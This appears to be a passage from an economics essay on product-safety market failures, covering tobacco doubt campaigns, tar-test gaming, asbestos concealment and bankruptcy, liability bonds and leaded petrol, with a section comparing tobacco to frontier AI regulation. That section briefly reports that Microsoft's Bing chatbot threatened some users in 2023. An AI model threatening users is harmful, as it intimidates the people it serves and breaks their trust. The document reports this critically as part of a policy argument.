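Cancer patients might remember their smoking differently because they were ill, so researchers next followed healthy people and tracked who died. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Covering Cancer?* describes the largest early American study, in which volunteers collected the smoking histories of 187,766 men. By June 1954, the death rate was more than 50% higher among regular cigarette smokers than among men who had never smoked.

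### How the industry sold doubt

The tobacco companies had already replied on January 4, 1954, with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced*, a summary in an archive of industry documents, lists 14 companies and trade associations as sponsors and puts the intended audience at 43 million Americans. The advertisement opened by discussing experiments on mice, although the strongest evidence came from studies of people. In the text that PBS reproduced, the sponsors promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" in charge of its research.

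Doubt about the link between cigarettes and cancer protected every brand equally, so no company had much reason to pay for it alone. A joint committee let the companies share the cost. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, describes the committee's founding as the start of a strategy of funding endless research instead of taking action.

Cigarette companies publicly stressed uncertainty about the harm of smoking, and one executive wrote, "Doubt is our product". Internal documents later showed that the companies' own research had confirmed the harm, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which uses tobacco as a historical case.

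A campaign of this kind can work without convincing anyone that smoking is safe. A smoker who thinks the scientists have an even chance of being right will treat $4 of expected harm as $2, and will pay half as much to avoid it. Opinion polls are consistent with this. In 1958, eight years after the first large studies, Gallup found that only 44% of Americans believed smoking caused cancer, and 78% did a decade later. Buyers did react to the early news, since cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 9% between 1952 and 1954, according to US government estimates, but it then rose to a record in 1963. The industry's campaign probably contributed to the recovery, but nobody can say how much, because addiction and the new filter cigarettes would also have kept people smoking.

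In 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. From 1966 cigarette packs had to carry a warning, but it said only that smoking "may be hazardous". Bommasani and colleagues describe how companies lobbied for this single line and against stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. The federal rule then overrode stricter action by the states.

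The companies paid no damages to individual smokers for about four decades after the first lawsuit in 1954, so λ, the share of the harm for which the seller pays, was close to zero. That changed in 1998, when the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, who were trying to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Bommasani and colleagues put the payments over the first 25 years at $200 billion to $240 billion. The amount each company owes depends on how many cigarettes it continues to sell, so the settlement resembles a tax. The largest manufacturers raised their prices by 45 cents a pack within days. Higher prices discourage smoking, but the settlement did little to reward safer design, because a company that invented a less dangerous cigarette would owe as much per pack as its rivals.

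The federal government brought its own case under a law against racketeering. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction, second-hand smoke and "light" cigarettes. She ordered the companies to publish corrections. After years of appeals, these began to appear in newspapers and on television in late 2017, 67 years after Doll and Hill's study.

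### Filters and "light" cigarettes

Cigarette companies competed on safety, or at least on its appearance. Filter cigarettes made up about 1% of American sales in 1950 and about half by 1960. Kent advertised its "Micronite" filter as a health protection, though the filter contained asbestos until 1956. Smokers had little reliable information for judging such claims. Consumers Union, an independent testing organisation, published laboratory results for 27 brands in February 1953 and complained that the industry's "hazy, happy, healthy" advertising could not provide reliable answers about tar and nicotine.

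In 1967, the US Federal Trade Commission introduced a standard test for tar in cigarette smoke. A machine took a two-second, 35-millilitre puff from each cigarette once a minute, and technicians weighed the tar it collected. Companies could then compete for low scores. One effective way to lower a score was to pierce tiny holes in the filter, so that air diluted the smoke.

The machine left the holes open, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers. Smokers also want a certain dose of nicotine, so if each puff contains less, they puff more often and inhale more deeply, which also brings in more tar. Someone who takes a 50-millilitre puff every 30 seconds draws in 100 millilitres a minute, nearly three times as much as the machine.

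Average machine-measured tar fell from nearly 40 milligrams per cigarette in the mid-1950s to about 12 in the late 1990s. A 2001 review by the US National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence that the changes in design had reduced disease among smokers as a whole. *Cigarette Tar Yields in Relation to Mortality from Lung Cancer* (Harris et al., 2004) compared deaths over six years among more than 900,000 American adults. Smokers of low-tar and very-low-tar brands died of lung cancer about as often as smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes. Only smokers of unfiltered high-tar cigarettes had a higher risk. The first filters may therefore have helped somewhat, but the later switch from regular to "light" brands gave no measurable protection. Anyone who switched to a light brand instead of quitting was worse off, and Kessler found that the companies knew this while they promoted light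 brands.

The economist John Calfee defended the market's early record. Calfee argued that cigarette companies' advertising in the early 1950s played on smokers' fears about rival brands, which spread the news that cigarettes were dangerous. In this account, competition then lowered tar quickly until 1960, when the Federal Trade Commission pressed companies to drop tar claims from their advertising. Regulators can suppress useful information, but these tar reductions were also measured by machine, so they do not show how much disease competition prevented.

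A cigarette that really was safer faced a different obstacle: to advertise it, a company would have had to admit that its other cigarettes were dangerous. The manufacturer Liggett treated tobacco with palladium and found that its smoke caused fewer tumours in mice, but never sold the product. James Mold, who had helped run the research, later testified that the company's lawyers feared this admission.

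The tar score shows that a market can improve a score buyers can see without giving them the protection they want. A legislator who wants to know whether competition has made a product safer should therefore check whether its users have less illness or injury. A better score on the industry's test proves little until someone has shown that harm in ordinary use falls when the score does.

### Did smokers already know?

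W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who studies risk, rejected the idea that smokers were unaware of the danger. In a 1985 survey of more than 3,000 Americans, people estimated on average that 43 out of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer. Smokers' average estimate was 37. Viscusi put the true figure between 5 and 10, and concluded in *Smoking: Making the Risky Decision* (1992) that smokers greatly overestimated the risk. An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains more generally that safety agencies assume buyers misjudge risks and seldom check whether they do.

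Viscusi's survey is good evidence that the public knew smoking was dangerous by 1985. It is much weaker evidence about the 1950s, when fewer than half of Americans believed that smoking was linked to cancer. It also measured fear of smoking in general, and smokers who had that fear could still believe that a light brand would protect them.

The psychologist Paul Slovic replied that the number a person gives an interviewer is a poor guide to what that person understands. People gave much lower figures for lung cancer when they had to consider other causes of death too. Many young smokers accepted that a lifetime of smoking was deadly but thought that the next cigarette, or the first few years, would do them no harm, because they expected to stop in time. In a later survey, more than 85% of adult smokers said they would not start if they could choose again. This does not prove that they were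 ignorant of the danger, since people can knowingly take a risk and still regret the result, but regret on this scale is hard to reconcile with the view that most smokers were content with their choice.

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, explain how smokers could know the risks and still choose badly by their own standards. They cite a survey in which 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of that group had quit by then.

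In Gruber and Köszegi's model, people give extra weight to the present. Suppose a cigarette brings $3 of pleasure and $4 of later harm, and a smoker counts everything in the future at half its value. Today, tomorrow's cigarette looks like $1.50 of pleasure against $2 of harm, so the smoker plans to refuse it. When tomorrow comes, the pleasure counts in full but the harm still counts for half, so the comparison is $3 against $2 and the smoker lights up. Gruber and Köszegi calculate that the harm people do to their later selves in this way could justify a tax of at least a dollar a pack, even if smoking harmed nobody else.

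The standard economic theory of addiction, from Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, gives no such reason for a tax, because it assumes that people foresee their addiction correctly and accept it. Both theories predict that smokers will cut down when they hear of a coming tax rise, as Gruber and Köszegi observed, so that behaviour cannot settle which is right. I find the students' failed predictions the strongest evidence against Becker and Murphy's theory, because people who foresaw their addiction correctly would not have been wrong so often. The case for the tax also depends on a value judgement, that the government should favour a smoker's plan to quit over the same smoker's desire for a cigarette now.

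### Harm to people who do not smoke

Smoking also harms other people, though on a smaller scale. The Surgeon General's 2014 report attributed about 480,000 American deaths a year to smoking, including about 41,000 among adults exposed to secondhand smoke. *The Price of Smoking* (Sloan et al., 2004) estimated the total cost at nearly $40 a pack for a 24-year-old smoker. The smoker bore about $33 of that, the smoker's family a little over $5 and everyone else about $1.50.

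On those figures, the buyer's own share of the harm, b, is about 0.8. A design that removed a tenth of the harm, or $4 a pack, would have been worth about $3.30 to a smoker who recognised the improvement. Hidden quality and addiction therefore explain much more of this market's failure than harm to outsiders does.

Viscusi went further and estimated in 1995 that smokers save other people roughly 30 cents a pack, on balance. He counted the savings on pensions and nursing-home care that smokers do not live to collect, then subtracted the costs of medical care, sick leave, life insurance, fires and the taxes lost when smokers die early. The estimate covers only shared budgets, so it leaves out the smoker's own lost years and the family's grief. Viscusi estimated deaths from second-hand smoke separately, and considered those figures much less certain.

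The answer also depends on who counts as an outsider. Daughety and Reinganum raise the case of a smoker's family, who breathe the smoke at home without having chosen to. If the household makes decisions together, its members' illnesses count as harm to the buyer. A child has no real say in those decisions, so it makes more sense to count the child as an outsider.

### Tobacco as a model for AI policy

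Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice on regulating AI. They conclude from the tobacco case that the public needs access to what companies know about their own products, and that independent experts must be able to check this information, because companies can distort even published evidence. Frontier developers know more than anyone else about their models' abilities and risks. In a 2024 index of openness that the report cites, major developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects on the world.

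In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examine how doubt is used to delay regulation. They compare a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, which urged caution until scientists understood tobacco better, with a similar-sounding 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill, citing a lack of evidence. They describe a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries also used against action on acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

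However, similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives. By 1965 researchers had followed hundreds of thousands of smokers, and the Surgeon General's committee had published its report. Anyone who asked for more proof then was setting aside a great deal of it. Nobody has comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI, so a careful scientist with no financial interest might ask for evidence in the same words as a lobbyist.

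This objection does not defeat Casper and colleagues' main proposal, which does not require anyone to judge motives. They distinguish rules that limit what a company may do with an AI system from rules about how the company works, such as a duty to register large models, report serious incidents or allow outside risk assessments. Lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, since they produce the missing evidence. Without such rules, companies have a motive to avoid writing down their worries, because a court might later find the records. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that reporting takes work and could lead to stricter laws, but reply that a democracy should not need protection from information.

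The two groups moved closer together over time. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues for setting a high standard of evidence before governments adopt far-reaching policies, and for not disclosing the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. But the California report recommends much the same kind of evidence-gathering as Casper and colleagues do.

The comparison with tobacco is weakest on denial. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Tobacco executives told their customers in 1954 that cigarettes were not dangerous. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives, and note that many have published safety frameworks. They also point out that a person can avoid much of the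 danger of smoking by not smoking, but nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society. Some of the most important faults in AI may be hidden from developers as well as buyers.

A public warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic applies to every developer, so it leaves buyers in the position of smokers who think all cigarettes are equally deadly. To reward the safer company, buyers would need to know how its model differs from a rival's, and companies have been less forthcoming about that. Casper and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.

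Safety tests could help buyers compare the dangers of different models, provided that the tests measure safety. A 2024 review by Ren and colleagues, cited by Casper and colleagues, found that many tests meant to show whether a model is harmless mostly reflected its general ability. A developer could raise its score on such a test by building a more capable model that was just as dangerous. Customers who chose the model for its higher score would be misled, much as smokers were by low tar numbers on cigarettes.

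## Checking whether the claim arrives while the seller can pay: asbestos

The decades between a first cigarette and a lung tumour helped hide the danger from smokers. A long delay also weakens liability, because a distant payment looks small to the company, which may fail before the payment is due. Both problems arose with asbestos, the subject of the longest and most expensive mass litigation in American history.

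### What thirty years does to a debt

A company that earns 8% a year on its money needs only about $99,000 today to have $1 million in 30 years. This is the effect that δ measures in the private-return formula. For a payment due in T years at an interest rate r,

δ = 1 / (1 + r)^T

| $1 million due in | Value today at 3% | At 5% | At 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | $744,000 | $614,000 | $463,000 |
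| 20 years | $554,000 | $377,000 | $215,000 |
| 30 years | $412,000 | $231,000 | $99,000 |
| 40 years | $307,000 | $142,000 | $46,000 |

At a discount rate of 8%, a company loses about $51,000 in present value if it spends $150,000 on a dust extractor that is certain to prevent one $1 million claim 30 years from now. If court awards grow by 3% a year, the same claim will cost $2.4 million when it arrives, or about $241,000 in present value, so the extractor pays for itself. The company's choice therefore depends on its guess about what juries will award in 30 years.

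If a company puts $99,000 into a fund today, it will have the million when the victims sue, so discounting alone does not leave them unpaid. But managers seldom save for claims that they expect nobody to make, and shareholders would rather have the dividend. The company may also close first. If it has a 2% chance each year of shutting down with nothing left, it has only a 55% chance of lasting 30 years, and the claim's expected cost to it in today's money falls from $99,000 to about $54,000. A plant manager who plans to leave in five years will be gone before the lawsuit. An insurer might give factories some reason to control their dust by charging dusty ones more, but only if it expects the claims when it sets the premium.

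### When the harm is larger than the company

The demolition company with a single digger was judgment-proof even though its victim could sue at once. In a 1986 article that gave this problem its name, Steven Shavell worked out how such a company chooses its level of care. Suppose a fire at a chemical depot would do $20 million of damage to nearby houses, and the owner can choose between three levels of care. The last three columns show the cost of care plus the damages that owners with different assets should expect to pay.

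| Care | Cost of care | Chance of fire | Owner with $20 million | Owner with $5 million | Owner with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 3% | $600,000 | $150,000 | **$30,000** |
| Basic | $20,000 | 2% | $420,000 | **$120,000** | $40,000 |
| Full | $120,000 | 1% | **$320,000** | $170,000 | $130,000 |

The owner with $20 million could pay for the whole fire and chooses full care, which is also the efficient choice. The owner with $5 million takes basic care, exactly as if the fire could destroy only $5 million worth of houses, and the owner with $1 million takes none. (The table ignores the small reduction in assets that comes from spending on care.)

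The poorest owner will also run too many depots. If a depot earns $100,000 before any fire losses, an owner who expects to pay $30,000 in damages will open it, even though the neighbours should expect to lose $600,000. The same reasoning applies to any company that could do more damage than it can pay for, including an AI developer.

Delay can leave even a very large company unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose each year's sales eventually cause $10 million of illness, and the illness takes 30 years to appear. By the time the first victims sue, the company has caused about $300 million of harm, and it cannot reduce that sum by stopping sales. If the illness appeared within a year, the first lawsuits would give the company a reason to change the product while it still owed little.

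### What the asbestos companies knew

Asbestos fibres resist fire and are flexible enough to weave, spray or pack. Johns-Manville, which dominated the American trade, was making 1,400 products by 1934, most of them with asbestos. *Coping with Insidious Injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988) describes the three main diseases caused by inhaling the dust. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, develops over 10 to 30 years. Lung cancer usually appears 20 to 30 years after the first exposure. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, stays hidden for 20 to 40 years and then kills quickly.

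The first warnings came from factories. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a British government inquiry about an asbestos worker who had died in his thirties with scarred lungs. The man had said he was the last survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. A 1918 bulletin from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, written by the insurance statistician Frederick Hoffman, called for more research and mentioned that life insurers in the United States and Canada generally turned asbestos workers away. The insurers had noticed the danger, but they protected themselves by refusing to cover the workers, which cost the employers nothing.

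In 1930 two British factory inspectors, the doctor E. R. A. Merewether and the engineer C. W. Price, reported on 363 asbestos workers. About a quarter had scarred lungs, and the proportion rose steeply with years in the trade. Merewether and Price also explained how to keep dust out of the air, and Britain introduced rules for asbestos factories the following year. The rules did little for the people who later cut and fitted asbestos insulation in ships and buildings.

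From 1930, manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic had good evidence that asbestos dust caused disease, and some practical advice on controlling the dust. Johns-Manville's executives argued that the British findings did not apply to America and blamed the "individual susceptibilities" of the workers who fell ill. They and executives at other companies repeatedly kept the subject out of the trade journal *Asbestos*. In 1935 Vandiver Brown, the company's chief lawyer, wrote to Sumner Simpson, the president of its largest competitor: "Our interests are best served by having asbestosis receive the minimum of publicity."

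The two men then organised joint research. The contract with the Saranac Laboratories in New York State let the companies funding the work decide whether to allow publication. Some of the studies published in the 1950s stressed that asbestosis does not cause cancer, which drew attention away from the evidence that asbestos does. Rival asbestos companies were sharing the cost of managing unfavourable findings two decades before the cigarette companies formed their research committee.

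Calhoun and Hiller report that Johns-Manville also did not tell employees when their medical examinations showed signs of disease. One plant's outside doctor reportedly learned only in 1972 that the plant used asbestos.

The US government could also have acted. About half of the people who worked in intense dust did so in shipyards that the government owned or controlled, mostly during the Second World War. *Courts as Policymakers* (Thiam, Jones and colleagues, 2020) says that the government concealed the hazard from shipyard workers during the war, and that neither the Navy nor the industry acted to reduce it. The government thus made much the same choice as Johns-Manville, although it had no shareholders and did not need to make a profit.

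Irving Selikoff, a doctor at Mount Sinai in New York, broke the companies' control over the evidence by using a union's membership records. He and his colleagues traced 632 insulation workers who had entered the trade before 1943. By the end of 1962, 45 of them had died of cancer of the lung or its lining, compared with the six or seven expected at ordinary death rates. These men had never worked in an asbestos factory, and their exposure was fairly light and intermittent. After the results appeared in 1964, Johns-Manville dropped its long-standing policy against putting health warnings on its asbestos products.

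### Why danger money did not solve the problem

In theory, workers can make an employer pay for danger long before any court does, by demanding higher wages. Suppose a trade gives one worker in ten a fatal disease, and workers value avoiding a death at $10 million, the figure in the air-crash example. Avoiding the risk is then worth $1 million to each worker, or $40,000 for each year of a 25-year career. Workers who discount a death 30 years away at 5% a year would still ask for about $9,000 a year extra. An employer who could remove the dust for less than that per worker would save money, even without a lawsuit or an inspector.

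A worker who has not heard of the disease does not ask for extra pay to cover the risk. Clarence Borel, who began fitting insulation in Texas in 1936, later testified that he had known the dust was bad for him but had never realised that it could kill him. In a dirty trade, such vague knowledge might raise wages by a few cents an hour.

Workers also could not easily learn from one another. Those who fell ill had usually left the trade by then, so the colleagues still at work looked healthy. Insulation workers moved from site to site, so no single employer gained a reputation for making them sick. The few people who could have seen the pattern were company doctors and executives, and revealing it would have raised their companies' wage bills.

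Once workers had Selikoff's figures, they pressed for protection, mainly through politics. Their unions lobbied with Selikoff for federal limits on dust, and in 1972 asbestos became one of the first substances regulated under the new workplace safety law. The limits came too late for people who had inhaled the fibres in wartime shipyards.

### The claims arrive

Sick workers in America usually could not sue their employers. State compensation schemes had replaced that right with fixed payments regardless of fault, but they were designed for accidents. By 1920, 45 states and territories had such laws, and only seven of them covered all occupational diseases. According to a federal review from the mid-1960s, quoted in *Deadly Dust* (Conk 2017), the time limits for claims were too short for slow diseases like those caused by asbestos. A worker could lose the right to compensation before having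 any symptoms.

Borel therefore sued the companies that had made the insulation. He died of mesothelioma before the case ended. In 1973 a federal appeals court ruled in *Borel v. Fibreboard* that manufacturers had to test for foreseeable dangers and warn the people who used their products. That opened the way for anyone who had worked with asbestos to sue its makers.

New suits against Johns-Manville rose from 159 in 1976 to 792 in 1978. In 1977 a lawyer for the victims found Simpson's correspondence from the 1930s, which undermined the company's claim that nobody had known enough to warn workers before 1964. After a delay of more than forty years, a victim's case can depend on whether such letters happen to survive.

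In 1976 Johns-Manville's insurers refused to renew its policies because they could not estimate future claims. The company and its earlier insurers also disagreed about when an asbestos injury happens. The insurers of the 1940s should pay if it happens when a worker first inhales the fibres, but if it happens when the disease appears, the insurer at that time should pay, which after 1976 was the company itself. Appeals courts disagreed, and most insurers relied on whichever theory favoured them and paid nothing in the meantime. Johns-Manville sued 27 of its insurers.

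Manville filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. At the end of 1981 it had assets worth $2.3 billion and faced about 12,800 plaintiffs. Each claim cost it an average of $16,000 in compensation and $23,400 in legal defence. Those claims, about $500 million in total, would not have ruined the company by themselves, but it also faced future claims from people who had already inhaled the dust and had not yet fallen ill.

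Many victims' lawyers called Johns-Manville's bankruptcy an abuse by a solvent company. Calhoun and Hiller defend it as a way to balance the interests of present and future victims. If a company pays every claim in full as it arrives, the people who fall ill first can use up the money, and those whose illness takes longest to appear get nothing. The court made Johns-Manville give a trust most of its shares, along with cash, bonds, insurance money and a fifth of its later profits. The planners expected the trust to pay $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

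The trust opened in 1988 and soon ran short of money. From 1995 it paid 10 cents for each dollar of a claim's assessed value, and in 2001 it cut that to 5 cents, so a worker with a claim worth $200,000 received $10,000. Shareholders also lost heavily, since the plan diluted their stock by 94%, but most of them were not the people who had collected the dividends of the 1930s and 1940s, so the losses fell on the wrong generation to create an incentive for safety.

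Other manufacturers followed Johns-Manville into bankruptcy, and lawyers began suing companies with weaker links to asbestos. *Asbestos Litigation* (2005), a RAND Corporation study, gives the fullest estimate of the total. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had made claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organisations, which together with their insurers had spent $70 billion. About 42 cents of each dollar went to victims, 31 cents to defence costs, and 27 cents to the victims' own lawyers and expenses. Thiam and colleagues give a later count of more than 850,000 plaintiffs and put the cost by 2018 at $70 billion. The true cost by then must be higher, since RAND's total had already reached $70 billion by 2002.

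Receiving 42 cents on the dollar is a poor result for victims, but it matters less for deterrence, because a company loses as much by paying a dollar to its lawyers as by paying one to a victim. The problem was that manufacturers paid hardly any of the $70 billion before 1970, when even a smaller bill could have led them to reduce shipyard workers' exposure to asbestos.

Thiam and colleagues credit successful lawsuits and stricter regulation with a steep fall in the manufacture and import of asbestos goods from the late 1970s. But the expectation of lawsuits may have made the earlier secrecy worse. Calhoun and Hiller argue that managers who fear a claim have a reason to withhold information from the people who might bring it, and executives in the 1930s planned their research with compensation claims in mind. Calhoun and Hiller conclude that collecting and publishing data on exposure and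 illness would prevent more hidden injuries than harsher punishment would. It would at least allow claims to be brought sooner. A regulator who had followed the insulation workers from 1930 could have had a result like Selikoff's in the 1950s.

### Asbestos today

People still die from asbestos because the diseases it causes take a long time to develop and because so many buildings still contain it. Campaigners cite an estimate of 40,000 American deaths a year, according to Mondaq's *EPA's 2024 Asbestos Ban Paused As Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance For Rule* (2025). Most deaths from asbestos are lung cancers, which also have other causes, so any such total depends on a statistical model. Counting mesothelioma deaths from death certificates gives a firmer minimum, since hardly anyone gets that cancer without exposure to asbestos. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 2,597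 mesothelioma deaths in 2015.

The United States took far longer than most rich countries to ban asbestos. Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) describes the first attempt, a 1989 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order to phase out most uses. An appeals court threw out most of the rule in 1991 because the agency had not shown that it was the "least burdensome" option. Congress removed that test in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported, but allowed some of those uses to continue for several years.

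Industry groups challenged the ban as too strict, and unions and health groups challenged it as too weak. In June 2025 the EPA said it would reconsider the rule, but a year later it was defending it in court (Borst 2026, *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court*). On November 19, 2026, the court dismissed all the challenges because none of the groups had proved its right to sue, so the rule stays in force. The judges did not decide whether the EPA had the power to make the rule. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* notes that the same court had recently struck down a similar rule on methylene chloride.

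### Do companies arrange to be unable to pay?

Johns-Manville was too large to avoid its debts by having few assets. A company that planned ahead might give its dangerous work to a small business with few assets, which could close before the first tumours appeared. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this strategy by studying how many small companies entered American industries between 1967 and 1980. In the early 1970s, courts became much more willing to award damages for diseases caused by work. If companies were trying to avoid those damages, small businesses should have multiplied fastest in industries where workers were exposed to long-term hazards such as carcinogens. The paper links the change in the law to a substantial change in the entry of small companies into risky industries.

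The timing fits, but hazardous industries differ from safe ones in many ways, and new workplace safety laws arrived in the same decade. A count of new companies also does not measure whether they made anyone ill.

Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* examines the harm itself. It compares accidental releases of toxic chemicals across American states from 1987 to 1995, as states adopted strict liability for polluters at different times. A simple comparison showed no benefit, but states with many spills may be more likely to pass strict laws, which could hide any benefit. When Alberini and Austin modelled the states' decisions to adopt these laws, strict liability appeared to make spills less serious. That result depends on how well their model explains why states changed their laws.

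*Accidents Waiting to Happen* also qualifies the earlier finding about small companies. One version describes the transfer of risky work to smaller companies as widespread. Another says that small companies may have specialised in riskier processes, but that liability laws have not necessarily increased their number. A count of new businesses could therefore fail to show dangerous work moving to companies that cannot pay.

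A large company can get similar protection from a subsidiary, a legally separate company that it owns, because limited liability normally covers parent companies as well as individual shareholders. Before 1998, some US courts made parent companies pay for a subsidiary's toxic waste if they controlled the subsidiary or could have. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which left parents liable mainly when they had run the polluting site themselves.

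Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the fact that the ruling gave parent companies new protection in some regions but changed little in others. They compared plants that had the same parent and used the same chemicals. Over the next five years, plants in the affected regions released 5% to 9% more toxic chemicals into the ground. They also made 15% to 17% fewer process improvements that would have reduced pollution, while their output hardly changed. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries with weak finances, which were the most likely to leave a parent with a bill.

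A regional boom is an unlikely explanation, because Akey and Appel found in an earlier draft that independent plants in the same regions, which had no parent to protect, showed no increase. The results still call for caution because companies report their own emissions, nearly 90% of the reports in that draft showed no ground pollution, and a pound of one chemical may do far more harm than a pound of another. Another study, summarised in the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, associates each extra layer of subsidiaries with 39% more toxic emissions. That figure is much larger, but the evidence is weaker because companies with dirty plants may choose to add layers.

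If companies take risks because they could never pay for the damage, requiring someone else to guarantee payment should change their behaviour. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, tested this on Texas oil and gas producers. When a well runs dry, its operator is supposed to plug it, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Many small operators went out of business instead and left the state with the wells. A 2001 law made every operator post a bond, usually an insurer's promise to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the operator did not.

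An operator with up to ten wells could meet the rule with a $25,000 bond. At a typical premium of 2%, the bond cost $500 a year. An insurer that distrusted the operator's finances or safety record might charge 15%, or $3,750, and ask for collateral. Each company had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and the renewal month depended on when it had first applied. Whether a company had to comply in January or December of 2002 was therefore close to random.

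An earlier version of the study, in Boomhower's dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), gives detailed results:

| Outcome | Change with the bond requirement |
|---|---|
| Producers leaving the industry | About 6% of all producers left at once, some 65% more than normal |
| Exits among the smallest 40% of producers | Up by about 12 percentage points |
| Exits among the largest 20% | No change |
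| Oil output of the smallest 80% that stayed | Down by about 4% |
| Departing companies that abandoned unplugged wells | Down by about half, from 7.8% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) | Down by 44% in a simple before-and-after comparison |

The companies that left had 42% more rule violations per well than those that stayed. About 22% of them faced plugging costs of more than twice their yearly revenue, compared with 9.5% of the others. But most of the companies that left did not have plugging costs that high, so the bonds may also have driven out some careful operators who were merely short of credit, as small companies complained at the time.

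The findings on exits and output are the most reliable because they rely on the near-random renewal dates. The environmental results mostly compare the years before and after the law, when other things might also have changed. Boomhower found no similar sudden drop in blowouts in neighbouring Louisiana, which makes a national cause less likely. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports, from the published article, that violations of water rules fell among small drillers but stayed about the same among large ones, which had always had enough assets to lose.

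The bonds worked even though they were small. At the state regulator's allowance of $2 a foot, plugging ten average wells would have cost about $66,000, well over twice the value of the bond. Even a partial guarantee brings in an insurer, which has a reason to check who can pay and does so before the drilling is finished.

An operator can also get rid of an old well by selling it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises research by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, who followed hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. The average well changes hands every 13 years, and less valuable wells tend to go to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similarly idle wells that had not been sold. Some of these sales make economic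 sense, because a small company with low costs can keep a poor well running for longer. But a regulator who checks only the finances of the company that drilled the well may be checking the wrong company, because a much weaker one may own the well when it needs plugging.

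## Checking who bears the harm: leaded petrol and the ozone layer

A Texas farmer with a leaking oil well on their land can usually find out who drilled it. But a child living beside a busy American road in 1970 breathed lead from thousands of passing cars, and no court could have worked out how much each driver or refinery owed. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors (GM), helped put lead into petrol in the 1920s. A few years later he helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, which later damaged the ozone layer.

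Buyers had almost no selfish reason to avoid leaded petrol or products containing CFCs, because nearly all the harm from any one purchase fell on other people. Lead mainly harmed people in the country that burned it, while CFCs from any country harmed people worldwide. Each government could therefore get rid of leaded petrol on its own, but governments needed a treaty to protect the ozone layer.

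### Why an informed driver would still buy leaded petrol

Drivers breathed lead too, so one might expect them to pay for clean petrol once they understood the danger. Imagine a city of one million people, all of them drivers who burn 600 gallons a year. Unleaded petrol costs 2 cents a gallon more, and each gallon prevents 20 cents' worth of illness, spread evenly over the city. The buyer's own share of that benefit, b in the private-return formula, is one millionth. Even if drivers understand the danger perfectly (q = 1) and nobody can sue (λ = 0), the return on a clean gallon is

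0.20 × (1/1,000,000 × 1 × 1) = $0.0000002

Over a year, a driver who switches pays $12 more and gets about a hundredth of a cent's worth of better health.

| Who buys unleaded petrol | This driver's extra fuel cost | Value of this driver's better health | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Only this driver | $12 | Almost nothing | –$12 |
| Everyone | $12 | $120 | $108 |
| Everyone except this driver | $0 | Almost $120 | Almost $120 |

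Each driver saves $12 by buying leaded petrol, whatever the others do, so everyone buys it and nobody gets the $108. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each driver would still have good reason to vote for a law against lead, because the law would also change what everyone else buys.

American refiners provided a rough test in 1970, when most of the big ones introduced a low-lead or lead-free petrol. Newsweek Feature Service's *CLEANER AIR Unleaded petrol in America* reported that October that lead-free petrol cost 1 to 3 cents a gallon more and that sales were stagnating. A year after the launch, Time reported that the new fuels made up little more than 3% of all petrol sold. A White House official told Newsweek that "it's just cheaper to pollute than not to", explaining why President Nixon had proposed a tax that would add about 2.3 cents to the price of a leaded gallon.

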